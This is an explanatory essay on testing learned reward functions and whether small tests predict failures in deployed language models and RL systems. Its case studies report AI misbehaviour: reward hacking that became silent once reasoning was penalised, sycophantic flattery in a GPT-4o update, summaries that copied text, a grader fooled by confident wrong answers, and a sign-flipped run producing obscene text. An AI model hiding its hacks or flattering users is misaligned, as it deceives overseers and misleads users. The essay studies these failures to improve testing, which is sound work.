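# Do small unit tests of learned reward functions predict failures in real deployments?

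## Learned rewards, small tests and what it means to predict a failure

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function turns the result into a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that the numbers rise. The system being trained, such as a robot controller or a language model, is called the policy. In chess or Go, the designer can write the reward function in one line because the rules define winning. Most useful work has no such rule, so developers collect human judgements of behaviour, fit a function to them, and train the policy on that function's scores. The fitted function is called a learned reward function. When it scores a language model's responses, it is called a reward model, and it is usually a neural network itself.

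A training run on a learned reward function is slow and costly, and mistakes in the reward show up late. So developers first run small, quick tests, such as whether the function scores a correct sum above a wrong one and whether the score stays the same when only the response's wording changes. Whether passing such tests is evidence about the running system is largely an empirical question. The question is easy to ask imprecisely, because "failure", "predict" and even "the reward" have more than one meaning.

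### Where the reward comes from

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it isn't clear which function. It is easy to write a rough one, such as a point for every dish the robot's camera can no longer see on the table, but the robot would then earn as much by pushing the plates off the edge as by washing them.

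One way around this is to have people demonstrate the task, then use an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm to look for a reward function that would explain the demonstrations. (Imitation learning skips the reward and trains the policy to copy the demonstrator directly.) But people can't demonstrate a task they can't do themselves, for instance when the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human one. They can often still recognise good behaviour, so another approach is to learn the reward function from their judgements. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Each answer took three to five seconds, and at most five hours of answers were enough to learn most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks in the study. Developers of language models do the same with pairs of responses to one prompt.

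A comparison gives a winner and no score. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the score of response A or, for a video clip, the sum of the rewards at each step. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the difference between two ratings giving the chance that one player beats the other. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) train reward models with the loss that follows from this formula, log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))). The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average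 loss.

A sound test compares scores for responses to the same prompt. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no predicted preference. A test that requires a score of, say, 4.0 for one response therefore checks something the training data did not determine. The training comparisons also pair responses to the same prompt, so the loss does not directly constrain how scores for different prompts relate.

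Fitting one number with this formula also assumes that people's preferences are stable and consistent. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that real preferences drift, depend on framing, can be circular, and have many dimensions. A reward model may therefore fit its data well and still misdescribe what people want. Christiano and colleagues partly allowed for inconsistency by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps any predicted probability at 0.95. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, call Bradley-Terry common and successful in language-model work, but say nobody had clearly explained why a model of game matches should suit responses that people compare so sparsely.

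### From human data to deployment

Human data is used to train a reward model, which scores behaviour. An optimiser uses those scores to select or change behaviour, and the resulting policy is deployed. Both kinds of optimiser are still standard. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) covers selection by reward-model score and reinforcement learning as core stages of language-model training.

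Best-of-N sampling is the simplest optimiser. The language model writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This changes no weights, but it magnifies the reward model's errors. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one kind of poor response, which makes up 1% of what the language model writes. With N = 16, at least one such response appears for about 15% of prompts, and the user gets it because it scores highest.

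Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the policy's weights a little so that high-scoring responses become more likely, over and over. To keep the policy near its starting point, developers usually subtract a KL penalty, so that training maximises

r(response) − β × log(probability under the trained policy / probability under the starting policy)

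on average over the policy's responses. Malik and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their main runs. At that value, a response that has become a thousand times likelier than it was at the start pays about 0.35 points, a gap at which people would prefer the better response only 59% of the time. A scoring error of several points easily outweighs that.

Each link admits its own tests, and each leaves something out.

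| Link | What a test can isolate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human data | Wrong or contradictory labels, kinds of behaviour with no examples | Whether the network learned the right thing from the data |
| Reward model | The order of scores on chosen inputs, with the network frozen | Scores on inputs nobody thought to choose |
| Optimiser | Whether it finds the best behaviour under a simple, known reward | Whether the real reward is worth maximising |
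| Policy | Behaviour on set tasks after training | Which earlier link caused a bad result |
| Deployment | Behaviour with real users and real settings | Cases that have not come up yet |

*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, gives the main reason to doubt that tests of individual components will together show how a whole system behaves. A trained model's poor accuracy is typically a joint effect of the data, the learning program and the underlying software library. Errors can grow or fade as they pass between components, and the behaviour people care about belongs to the whole system, so testing problems tend to move from the unit level to the system level.

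### The vocabulary of software testing

*Faults, Errors, Failures* (Praphamontripong, 2026), a set of university course slides, includes a function that counts the zeros in a list. A shop could keep its stock levels in such a list and use the function to count sold-out products, so that another program can reorder them. The function should start at the first entry, but by mistake it starts at the second.

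That line of code is the fault, a defect in the program. A failure is the wrong behaviour that follows when the program runs. With stock levels of 0, 4 and 6, the function returns 0 instead of 1, and the shop orders nothing. With 4, 6 and 0, it correctly returns 1, even though the faulty line ran.

A unit test calls the counting function alone, on one list, and compares the answer with the expected one. A whole-system test enters a day's sales at the till and checks that the right order reaches the supplier. Both tests need an oracle, which is a source for the correct result. For the counting function, anyone can get that result by counting the zeros. But *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) observes that developers often have no detailed specification to check against and fall back on slow manual verification. The correct result is even harder to determine when a learned reward function scores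 a condolence letter.

Once the function is repaired, we can damage it on purpose by making mutants, which are copies with one small planted fault each. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) gives a typical example, changing "equals" to "does not equal" in a condition. In the shop's function, this change makes the program count the products still in stock. A test kills a mutant when its result on the mutant differs from its result on the original. The list 4, 6, 0 kills this one, because the original returns 1 and the mutant returns 2. The same list misses a second mutant that contains the old fault, so a test suite with only that list kills one mutant of two, a mutation score of 50%. A third change, from "stop when the position reaches or passes the end" to "stop when the position equals the end", never alters any result, since the position moves up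 one at a time. This is an equivalent mutant, which the score excludes. How closely killing planted faults correlates with catching real ones is a separate empirical question.

Praphamontripong lists four conditions for a tester to see a failure. The test must reach the fault, the fault must corrupt the program's internal state, the corruption must spread to the output, and the tester must look at the part of the output that is wrong. The list 4, 6, 0 does not meet the third condition. In a typical neural reward model, nearly every input passes through the same weights, so reaching the defect is seldom hard. The tester has to find an input on which those weights give a wrong score. For the whole system to fail, that wrong score must also change what the optimiser picks or reinforces.

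Software engineers still rely heavily on unit tests. Google recommends a mix of about 80% unit tests and 20% broader ones, because small tests are fast and point to the cause when they fail. In *Larger Testing*, a chapter on Google's broader tests, Graves explains that unit tests cover only what their author imagined and run without real data or real dependencies. Configuration changes, which unit tests alone cannot check, are the leading cause of Google's major outages. A misplaced decimal point in a KL coefficient would be a configuration error of this kind, and every test of the reward model would still pass.

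### What "predict" can mean

Suppose developers test 100 learned reward functions and then use all of them, whatever the result. The numbers here are invented.

| | Later causes a failure | Causes no failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the test | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| Passes the test | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The test caught 60 of the 80 bad reward functions, or 75% (first column). For a developer whose reward function has just passed, the second row is more relevant. Of the 36 reward functions that passed, 20 (56%) went on to cause a failure, compared with 94% of those that failed the test. The test does predict failure in the sense that these two rates differ, but a reward function that passes is still more likely than not to cause a failure.

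How well a test result predicts failure depends on how common bad reward functions are. If the same test, which detects 75% of bad reward functions and raises false alarms on 20% of good ones, is applied to 200 reward functions of which only 20 are bad, it passes 149, and 5 of those (about 3%) later fail. But most of the alarms are now false (36 of 51). A false alarm may mean that the test is badly specified, and Google warns its engineers that this may be the reason for any failed test.

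In practice the top row is mostly blank, because developers don't deploy reward functions that fail their tests and so nobody learns how those would have performed. To fill it in, researchers have to train policies on reward functions they expect to be poor. Malik and colleagues deliberately made some by flipping the preferences in a training set.

Their paper uses "predict" in the other common sense, to mean that test scores correlate with later performance. Across 113 reward models, average benchmark score and average performance under best-of-16 sampling had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. A correlation that strong is useful for choosing among candidates, but it doesn't give the failure rate among models that pass. Calculating that rate requires a passing score and a definition of failure. The 113 models also covered a wide range of scores, and correlations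 are usually weaker among candidates with similar scores. Finally, an average over tasks can hide a rare, serious failure that even the top-scoring models share.

Predicting whether a reward model will fail requires specifying how it will be used. A reward model that is good at picking the best of 16 responses may do badly under PPO, which can push the policy towards responses the starting model would almost never write.

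### The algorithm and the reward model it produced

When people say they have "tested the reward", they may have tested the algorithm that turns human data into a reward function, or just one reward model that the algorithm produced. Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, compare the training algorithm to a programmer and the trained model to the program the programmer wrote. They sketch a test for each. The test of the algorithm runs the training procedure and checks that the resulting model fits its training data. The test of the model loads a finished model and checks its accuracy on fresh examples.

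Some tests of learned rewards grade the training algorithm, and others grade a finished reward model. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), the first diagnostic suite for reward learning, grades algorithms by training each one from 15 random starting points per task and averaging the results. *RewardBench 2* grades finished reward models on 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the model has to pick the one right response out of four. An algorithm can have a good average even if one run goes badly, and that run may be the one somebody deploys. A reward model's good result no longer applies once the developers retrain it on new data.

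The confusion gets worse when the evidence about a learned reward function is the performance of a policy trained at the same time. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze learned reward functions and trained new policies on them from scratch. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they did ten runs of reward learning at each setting and trained five new policies on each resulting reward function. Giving the original policy more training during reward learning improved that policy but made the new ones worse. They think this is probably because a skilled policy supplies mostly clips of good running, so the reward function learns little about the clumsy movements a new policy makes early in training.

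A second experiment used a small grid with two rooms, where the true reward is for staying in the inner one. The original policy rarely left that room, and a single reward network gave stray high scores to places outside it. Some new policies pursued those scores and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five networks fixed this problem but barely changed the original policy's performance, so testing only that policy would have given no reason to prefer either design.

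These environments were simple and the human answers were simulated, and McKinney and colleagues caution that the remedies may not work in larger environments. Extra training clearly did harm in HalfCheetah but caused no significant harm in the grid environments, so a developer who tested only on grids would have missed the problem.

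## Listing the failures the tests must catch

A tester has to decide which failures to look for before writing any tests. Developers of several large language models have published accounts of reward failures, usually with enough detail to work out the smallest test that would have caught each one. It is harder to say whether anyone would have thought to write that test beforehand.

Sorting the cases by where the repair has to go gives four groups. A code fault is in the program around the reward model, which may give the model the wrong text or alter its score before the score reaches the optimiser. In a human data fault, the reward model accurately learns labels that favour the wrong thing. In a learned function fault, the network acquires a preference that nobody meant to teach it. In an interaction fault, each part works as intended, but the policy still goes wrong when it trains on all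 of them together. Some cases belong in two groups.

### Faults in the code

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on human judgements of its writing. In one task, the model had to continue a passage from a book in a positive tone, and labellers picked the best of four continuations. While reorganising its code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward.

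*Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2019) describes a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the text stayed fluent. The explanation is consistent if "the reward" here means everything that training maximises, the score minus the penalty. Reversing all of that would reward the policy for drifting away from ordinary English. Reversing the penalty a second time restores it, so the policy seeks the lowest-scoring text that still reads naturally. The labellers' instructions told them to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy soon wrote nothing else. OpenAI mentions no automatic check on the run. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only when training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller halt a bad run, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets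 any worker stop the assembly line.

The smallest test here takes two continuations, one cheerful and one obscene, and checks that the cheerful one gets the larger number. The test has to read the numbers the optimiser receives. If the reward model gives the cheerful text 2 and the obscene text −3, and the sign flips afterwards, the optimiser receives −2 and 3, but a test of the reward model alone still passes. A programmer could easily have thought of this test in advance, since sign errors are a familiar kind of bug and rerunning tests after reorganising code is ordinary practice.

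A more recent code fault is harder to spot because the output looks normal. Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought or CoT, before they answer. Developers want to read that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, so they try to keep it out of the reward, because a model that loses reward for what it writes there may stop writing it. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes covered office tasks, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases a preference model, another name for a reward model, was also given the reasoning. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.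 Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the way Mythos Preview reasons.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or collecting the reward without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any production model. According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about hacking became 61% rarer over the run, while features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

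For every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 were silent. If the rise in hack-like features means 26% more hacks, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent, and the number openly mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by how often the reasoning mentioned hacking would have seen a large improvement while the hacking got worse. In a comparable run where the reward could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly level, so exposing the reasoning to the reward probably caused the silence. The comparison does not show whether exposing the reasoning also caused the extra hacking.

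Before training, Anthropic screened its environments for possible reward hacks and for prompts that did not match their rewards. It found many problems but still trained on environments with the exposure error. A unit test of the preference model would also have missed the error if the tester had assembled the input by hand, because the defect was in the program that assembled the real input.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes two small tests, one of which is to read 100 random samples of exactly what the reward receives. With 8% of episodes affected, about eight of the 100 would show the fault, and the chance of seeing none is roughly 1 in 4,000 (0.92¹⁰⁰). But the critique also describes an earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6 that affected less than 0.01% of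 samples. At a rate of 0.01%, reading 100 samples would catch the fault about 1% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it would require about 30,000 samples.

No one will read 30,000 samples, but a program can run the other test that many times. The program takes a finished episode, replaces only the reasoning, and checks whether the reward changes. Some graders give slightly different scores to identical text, so the tester first scores the unchanged episode several times to measure that variation, then looks for shifts larger than it.

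Someone who knew that the reward function was not supposed to be given the reasoning could have thought of either test. Redwood Research attributes the exposure of reasoning in an older model, Claude Opus 4, to unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid it. A person who audits 100 samples without being told that the reasoning should be hidden may see it in every one and find nothing wrong.

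### Faults in the human data

The GPT-2 project had a second fault, which no inspection of the code would have found. The team also trained the model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 four-way comparisons for its main models, but the trained model mostly copied whole sentences. Only 2.5% of the sentences in its news summaries did not appear in the article, compared with 96.7% in human-written summaries. For Reddit posts, the figures were 29% and 98.9%.

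The team had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not told them to penalise copying. A hurried labeller can approve a copied sentence almost at a glance. The labellers even preferred the first three sentences of an article to a human-written summary of it. The team disagreed, and thought the human summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better.

The same labellers did the evaluation that passed. Testing the reward model on fresh comparisons from them would have had the same weakness. A reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would have favoured copying even more reliably. The smallest useful test needs a different judge. The researchers could have written a dozen pairs, each with an accurate summary in new words and a copied passage that misses the point, and compared their own choices with the labellers'.

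It is less clear that the authors would have thought to test for copying, or that copying was a fault. They judged 29 of 30 news summaries from the trained model accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the original GPT-2. Copying made the summaries much more truthful. Until someone decided how much copying was too much, a test had no correct answer to check against.

The team's data collection also made small tests harder. Labelling, reward-model training and policy training ran at the same time, and labels came back about 30 minutes after the model wrote a sample. OpenAI reported that a bug in any component would break the whole system, that individual components were awkward to debug in isolation, and that the team often discovered drops in label quality only after training. It recommended collecting labels in large batches and training between them, which would also give a tester time to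 check each batch.

### Faults in the learned function

In late 2025, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common. No evaluation score fell. Staff looked into the model's verbal habits because users had complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked them to include goblins in the check.

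The figures did not look alarming at the time. Mentions of goblins rose again after GPT-5.4, and staff found them concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as responses without it. OpenAI had trained the personality with a separate reward signal. Staff compared outputs from the same training tasks with and without the creature words, and in 76.2% of the datasets the signal tended to score the outputs with creatures higher.

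OpenAI doesn't explain how it built this signal. If the people or examples behind it also favoured creatures, the fault began in the data. Either way, the smallest test is a pair of responses that differ in one word. The personality was meant to be playful, so a playful metaphor should score higher than a dull sentence. A fair pair therefore compares "a little goblin in the code" with an equally playful metaphor that has no creature in it. Editing a single phrase also keeps the rest of the response the same. OpenAI's audit compared whatever outputs the model wrote, so the ones with goblins may have been livelier in other ways too.

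Nobody would have written a test for the word "goblin" in advance. They might have written a program that checks, for every common word, whether responses containing it score unusually well. With 10,000 words and a 5% chance that any harmless word looks suspicious by luck, this would raise about 500 false alarms for someone to sort through. When OpenAI later searched its training data for other odd creatures, it found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

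A reward model that scores confident wrong answers as correct is easier to foresee. Anthropic tested its training monitor for reward hacking on a set of realistic hacks. The monitor detected about 90% of them often enough to rate them as severe. It did not reliably detect one in which the model states a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepts it. A tester can check a grader for this failure by having it score the same wrong answer in hesitant and in confident wording, then comparing both scores with the score for a plainly worded right answer.

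### Faults in the interaction of reward and policy

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see something was wrong, and they changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

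OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This can happen even when nothing is wrong with either signal. In an invented example, a user has written a furious resignation letter at midnight and asks for an opinion. One reply suggests waiting until morning, and another cheers the user on. The primary signal scores them 2 and 1. The thumbs signal, which correctly predicts what the user will like, scores them 0 and 3. If the thumbs signal is added with a weight of 0.2, the totals are 2.0 and 1.6, and the cautious reply wins. At a weight of 0.5, the totals are 2.0 and 2.5, and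 the encouraging reply wins. Separate tests of the two signals give the same results at both weights, because neither signal has changed.

The smallest test is therefore this pair of replies, scored with every signal at its final weight. It would catch the failure only if the tester chose a prompt for which the combined score favors the sycophantic reply. It might also miss part of the problem, because OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

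OpenAI's tests of the whole system failed to catch an interaction fault. The combined model's results on the standard evaluation datasets generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results instead and later called that the wrong decision. None of the evaluations required for launch tracked sycophancy. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback that had just become a reward, so good ratings were weak evidence that the model behaved well. The GPT-2 summaries had the same problem, because the labellers judged a model trained on their own preferences.

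OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while before the launch, and the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged it. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, at any level, that could stop a launch.

The goblins, too, were partly an interaction fault. OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred to the other setting. It also fed model outputs back in as training examples, which can reinforce a habit. GPT-5.5 began training before anyone had found the cause, and it used the words more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it. A test of the reward alone could have found the preference for creatures, but it couldn't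 have shown how far the habit would spread. Experiments that deliberately create interaction faults, such as McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid, are better suited to studying that spread.

### Hindsight and unpublished cases

A fault looks more predictable once you know what it was. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the exposed reasoning in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable process for catching it would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Redwood made these estimates as an outsider after the event and describes them as wild speculation. They also cover only one test, which before the event would have competed for time with tests for every other fault that seemed equally likely.

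Written evidence from before the event is a better guide to what was foreseeable. Sycophancy was foreseeable by that standard, because it was in the Model Spec. The copying probably wasn't, since nothing in the instructions to labellers suggests that anyone had considered it. The goblins were foreseeable only as an example of a much broader fault, a reward model that rewards an irrelevant feature. A team can collect this kind of evidence about itself by writing a dated list of expected faults before each training run and later counting how many of the faults that occurred were on it.

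Some failures would still be missing from the list. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures inevitably appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use, however much its developers test it. This fits Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview, whose most concerning behaviour in early trials came up while staff were using it for complex work, not in the evaluation suite. But a fault is no longer hard to foresee once it has happened. Exposed reasoning has now turned up at two companies, and more than once at Anthropic, so a developer who doesn't test for it today can't claim that the problem was obvious only in hindsight.

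Published incidents are also a poor guide to how common each fault is, because a developer has to notice a fault and then choose to publish it. Obscene text and goblins are easy to notice, but exposed reasoning leaves no obvious mark on the output, and at Anthropic the same error affected three models. Faults that a test catches early rarely become incidents. Anthropic found and fixed numerous problems before training, but its report mentions them in only half a sentence. If small tests stopped 95 faults out of 100 and developers published the other five, the tests would look useless because they had missed every published case.

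These cases also come from only three companies, all working on language models. Robots and game-playing systems have other faults, such as termination bias in imitation learning, where the reward depends on how long an episode lasts as well as on how well the policy acts. Catalogues of real reinforcement learning bugs help fill this gap because they draw on a different sample.

### A starting fault list

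A tester can start from these faults, remove any that can't occur in their system, and add others as they turn up. The code tests come first because they take little effort and have clear right answers.

| Source | Fault | Small test |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The score changes sign or scale on its way to the optimiser | Score one clearly good and one clearly bad response, and read the numbers the optimiser receives |
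| Code | The KL penalty has the wrong sign or size | Keep the score fixed and raise the log-ratio by 1; the total should fall by β |
| Code | The reward sees text that it should not | Change only that text; the reward should stay the same |
| Human data | Labellers favour a shortcut, such as copying | Have the developers judge a few pairs in which the shortcut is the worse choice, and compare their answers with the labellers' |
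| Human data | Label quality drops partway through | Put a few pairs with agreed answers into every batch |
| Learned function | An irrelevant word or style raises the score | Swap it for an equivalent in many responses; the average change should be close to zero |
| Learned function | Confident wording makes a wrong answer look right | Score a confident wrong answer against a plain right one |
| Interaction | One reward signal outweighs another | Score a candid and a flattering reply with all signals at their final weights |
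| Interaction | The policy does only the part of the task that the reward checks | Score a complete piece of work against one that covers only that part |
| Interaction | A habit spreads beyond the setting where the reward applies | Do a short training run and count the habit inside and outside that setting; no test of the reward alone can show this |

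## Deciding what the correct reward is

Nearly every test on the fault list requires somebody to know which of two responses deserves the higher score. Software engineers call the difficulty of knowing the right answer the oracle problem. It affects all testing but is unusually severe for learned rewards, because developers train a reward function only when nobody can write the correct one down.

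### Programs written to find the answer

Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982) deals with software whose output nobody can check in the ordinary way. The survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) quotes a description of such programs as "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". A program that computes the trillionth digit of pi is an example, because someone who already had the digit would have no reason to write it.

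Barr and colleagues define the ground truth as an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, and add that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. Real oracles can be unsound, meaning they accept some incorrect results and let the tester miss a failure, or incomplete, meaning they reject some correct results and raise false alarms. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* therefore treats an oracle as a useful tool that sometimes leads to the wrong decision.

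The trillionth digit of pi has one correct value, even if nobody knows it. The correct reward is harder to decide, because two thoughtful people can permanently disagree about which of two condolence letters is better.

Testers therefore use partial oracles, which give an answer for only some inputs. The easiest to use don't require anyone to judge the quality of a response. A score that isn't a number is always wrong, and so is a score that changes when the same text is processed in a different batch. The previous version of the reward model can also serve as an oracle, as in ordinary regression testing, where engineers rerun old inputs and look for changes. This catches accidental changes, but it also carries over the old version's faults, and developers usually retrain a reward model to change some of its scores.

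### A known true reward, and when two rewards are the same

In a toy task, the designer can write the true reward, use it to simulate human judgements, and compare the reward learned from them with the original. The correct reward is then known exactly, but only for a task with no practical use. The comparison takes care, because two reward functions can give different values for every input and still train the same behaviour.

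Adding a constant to the reward is the simplest case. If every episode lasts 100 steps, an extra point per step adds 100 points to every behaviour's total and leaves the ranking unchanged. But if the policy can affect when the episode ends, the extra point rewards it for prolonging the episode. A reward model that scores each whole response once avoids this problem. Even adding a different constant for each prompt does no harm, since the policy doesn't choose its prompts.

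Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also preserves the ranking. But in training with a KL penalty of weight β, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so it can produce a different policy. Best-of-N sampling, by contrast, uses only the order of the rewards, so cubing every reward wouldn't change which response it picks.

A less obvious case comes from reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards along the way to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, recall a simulated cyclist that earned a bonus for moving towards its goal and paid nothing for moving away. It learned to ride in small circles near the start. Their remedy gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to each move from s to s′ the amount

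F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. When the policy leaves a state, it loses the added reward it gained by arriving, so it gains nothing by going round in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this addition never changes which policies are optimal, and that no other form of added reward can guarantee this in every environment.

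Suppose a flat has a hall, a doorway and a kitchen in a row. The true reward is 1 for any move that ends in the kitchen, where the episode stops. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the doorway has a potential of 2, and the hall and kitchen each have a potential of 0.

| Move | True reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to doorway | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Doorway to kitchen | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −1 |
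| Doorway to hall | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −2 |

The robot makes the same choice at the doorway under both rewards, even though the shaped reward gives it −1 for entering the kitchen, which looks like a sign error. From the hall, walking straight to the kitchen is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the true reward and 1.8 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.9 under the shaped one. From the doorway, going straight in is worth 1 under the true reward and going back to the hall first is worth 0.81, while the shaped values are −1 and −1.19. Shaping lowers both values by 2, the potential of the doorway, so going straight in is still better.

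If the reward keeps the bonus of 1.8 but drops the penalty for leaving the doorway, walking to the kitchen is worth 1.8 + 0.9 = 2.7, while pacing between the hall and the doorway forever is worth about 9.5, so the robot never reaches the kitchen. This reward would pass a unit test that expects a positive reward for entering the kitchen, but the harmless reward would fail it.

The proof covers only optimal policies. Shaping is used because it changes how a policy learns, so a training run that stops early can end with different behaviour under two equivalent rewards.

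### Measuring the distance between rewards

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, built a measurement on this theory, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first converts each reward function to a standard form. Leaving out actions to keep the formula short, that form is

C(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + average of [γ R(s′, S′) − R(s, S′) − γ R(S, S′)]

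where S and S′ are states drawn independently at random. If R contains a shaping term, every potential turns up with a plus sign as often as with a minus sign, and they all cancel. In the flat, with the three places equally likely, the move from hall to doorway had rewards of 0 and 1.8. It comes out at −0.33 in both standard forms. The move into the kitchen, with rewards of 1 and −1, comes out at 0.67 in both.

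EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposed ones. Positive scaling doesn't change the correlation, and the standard form has already removed any added constant. The tester therefore has to check separately for a harmful constant in tasks where episodes can end early.

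The correlation between the learned and correct rewards depends heavily on the sample. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and a learned reward wrongly gives 1.5 to one move in 10,000, the correlation hardly changes, but a policy that can repeat that move may do nothing else. Gleave and colleagues proved a limit on how much true reward a policy can lose if it is optimal for a reward close to the true one. That limit loosens as the policy makes more moves that were rare in the sample.

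The averages also include impossible moves, such as going from hall to kitchen without passing the doorway. A learned reward has seen no data on these moves, so its scores for them are more or less arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2022) uses a model of the environment to keep the comparison close to possible moves, which helps only if the tester has such a model. *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances for which a small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss and a large distance means that a large loss is possible.

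Unless one of the two rewards being compared is the true reward, all of these distances measure only agreement. Software engineers sometimes use agreement as evidence that a program is correct, by having a separate team write a second version, which Barr and colleagues call a pseudo-oracle. Agreement between two reward models trained on the same comparisons is weaker evidence, because any fault in the comparisons will probably show up in both models.

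### Agreed orderings and labels

Language model tasks seldom have a true reward to compare with, so most tests use pairs of responses in which one is agreed to be better. For example, a correct sum should score higher than a wrong one, but the tester doesn't have to decide how much higher.

A test can rank two responses correctly and still be bad if they differ in some other way that gives the answer away. In the maths section of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, every right answer is in a LaTeX box and every wrong one is under an "Answer" heading. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) swapped the two formats, and accuracy dropped from above 95% to as low as 73%. Part of the reward models' original accuracy therefore came from scoring the boxed format higher. Agreement on which response is better is also easiest to reach when the pair is easy, and some questions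 have several equally good answers, which RewardBench 2 tests separately.

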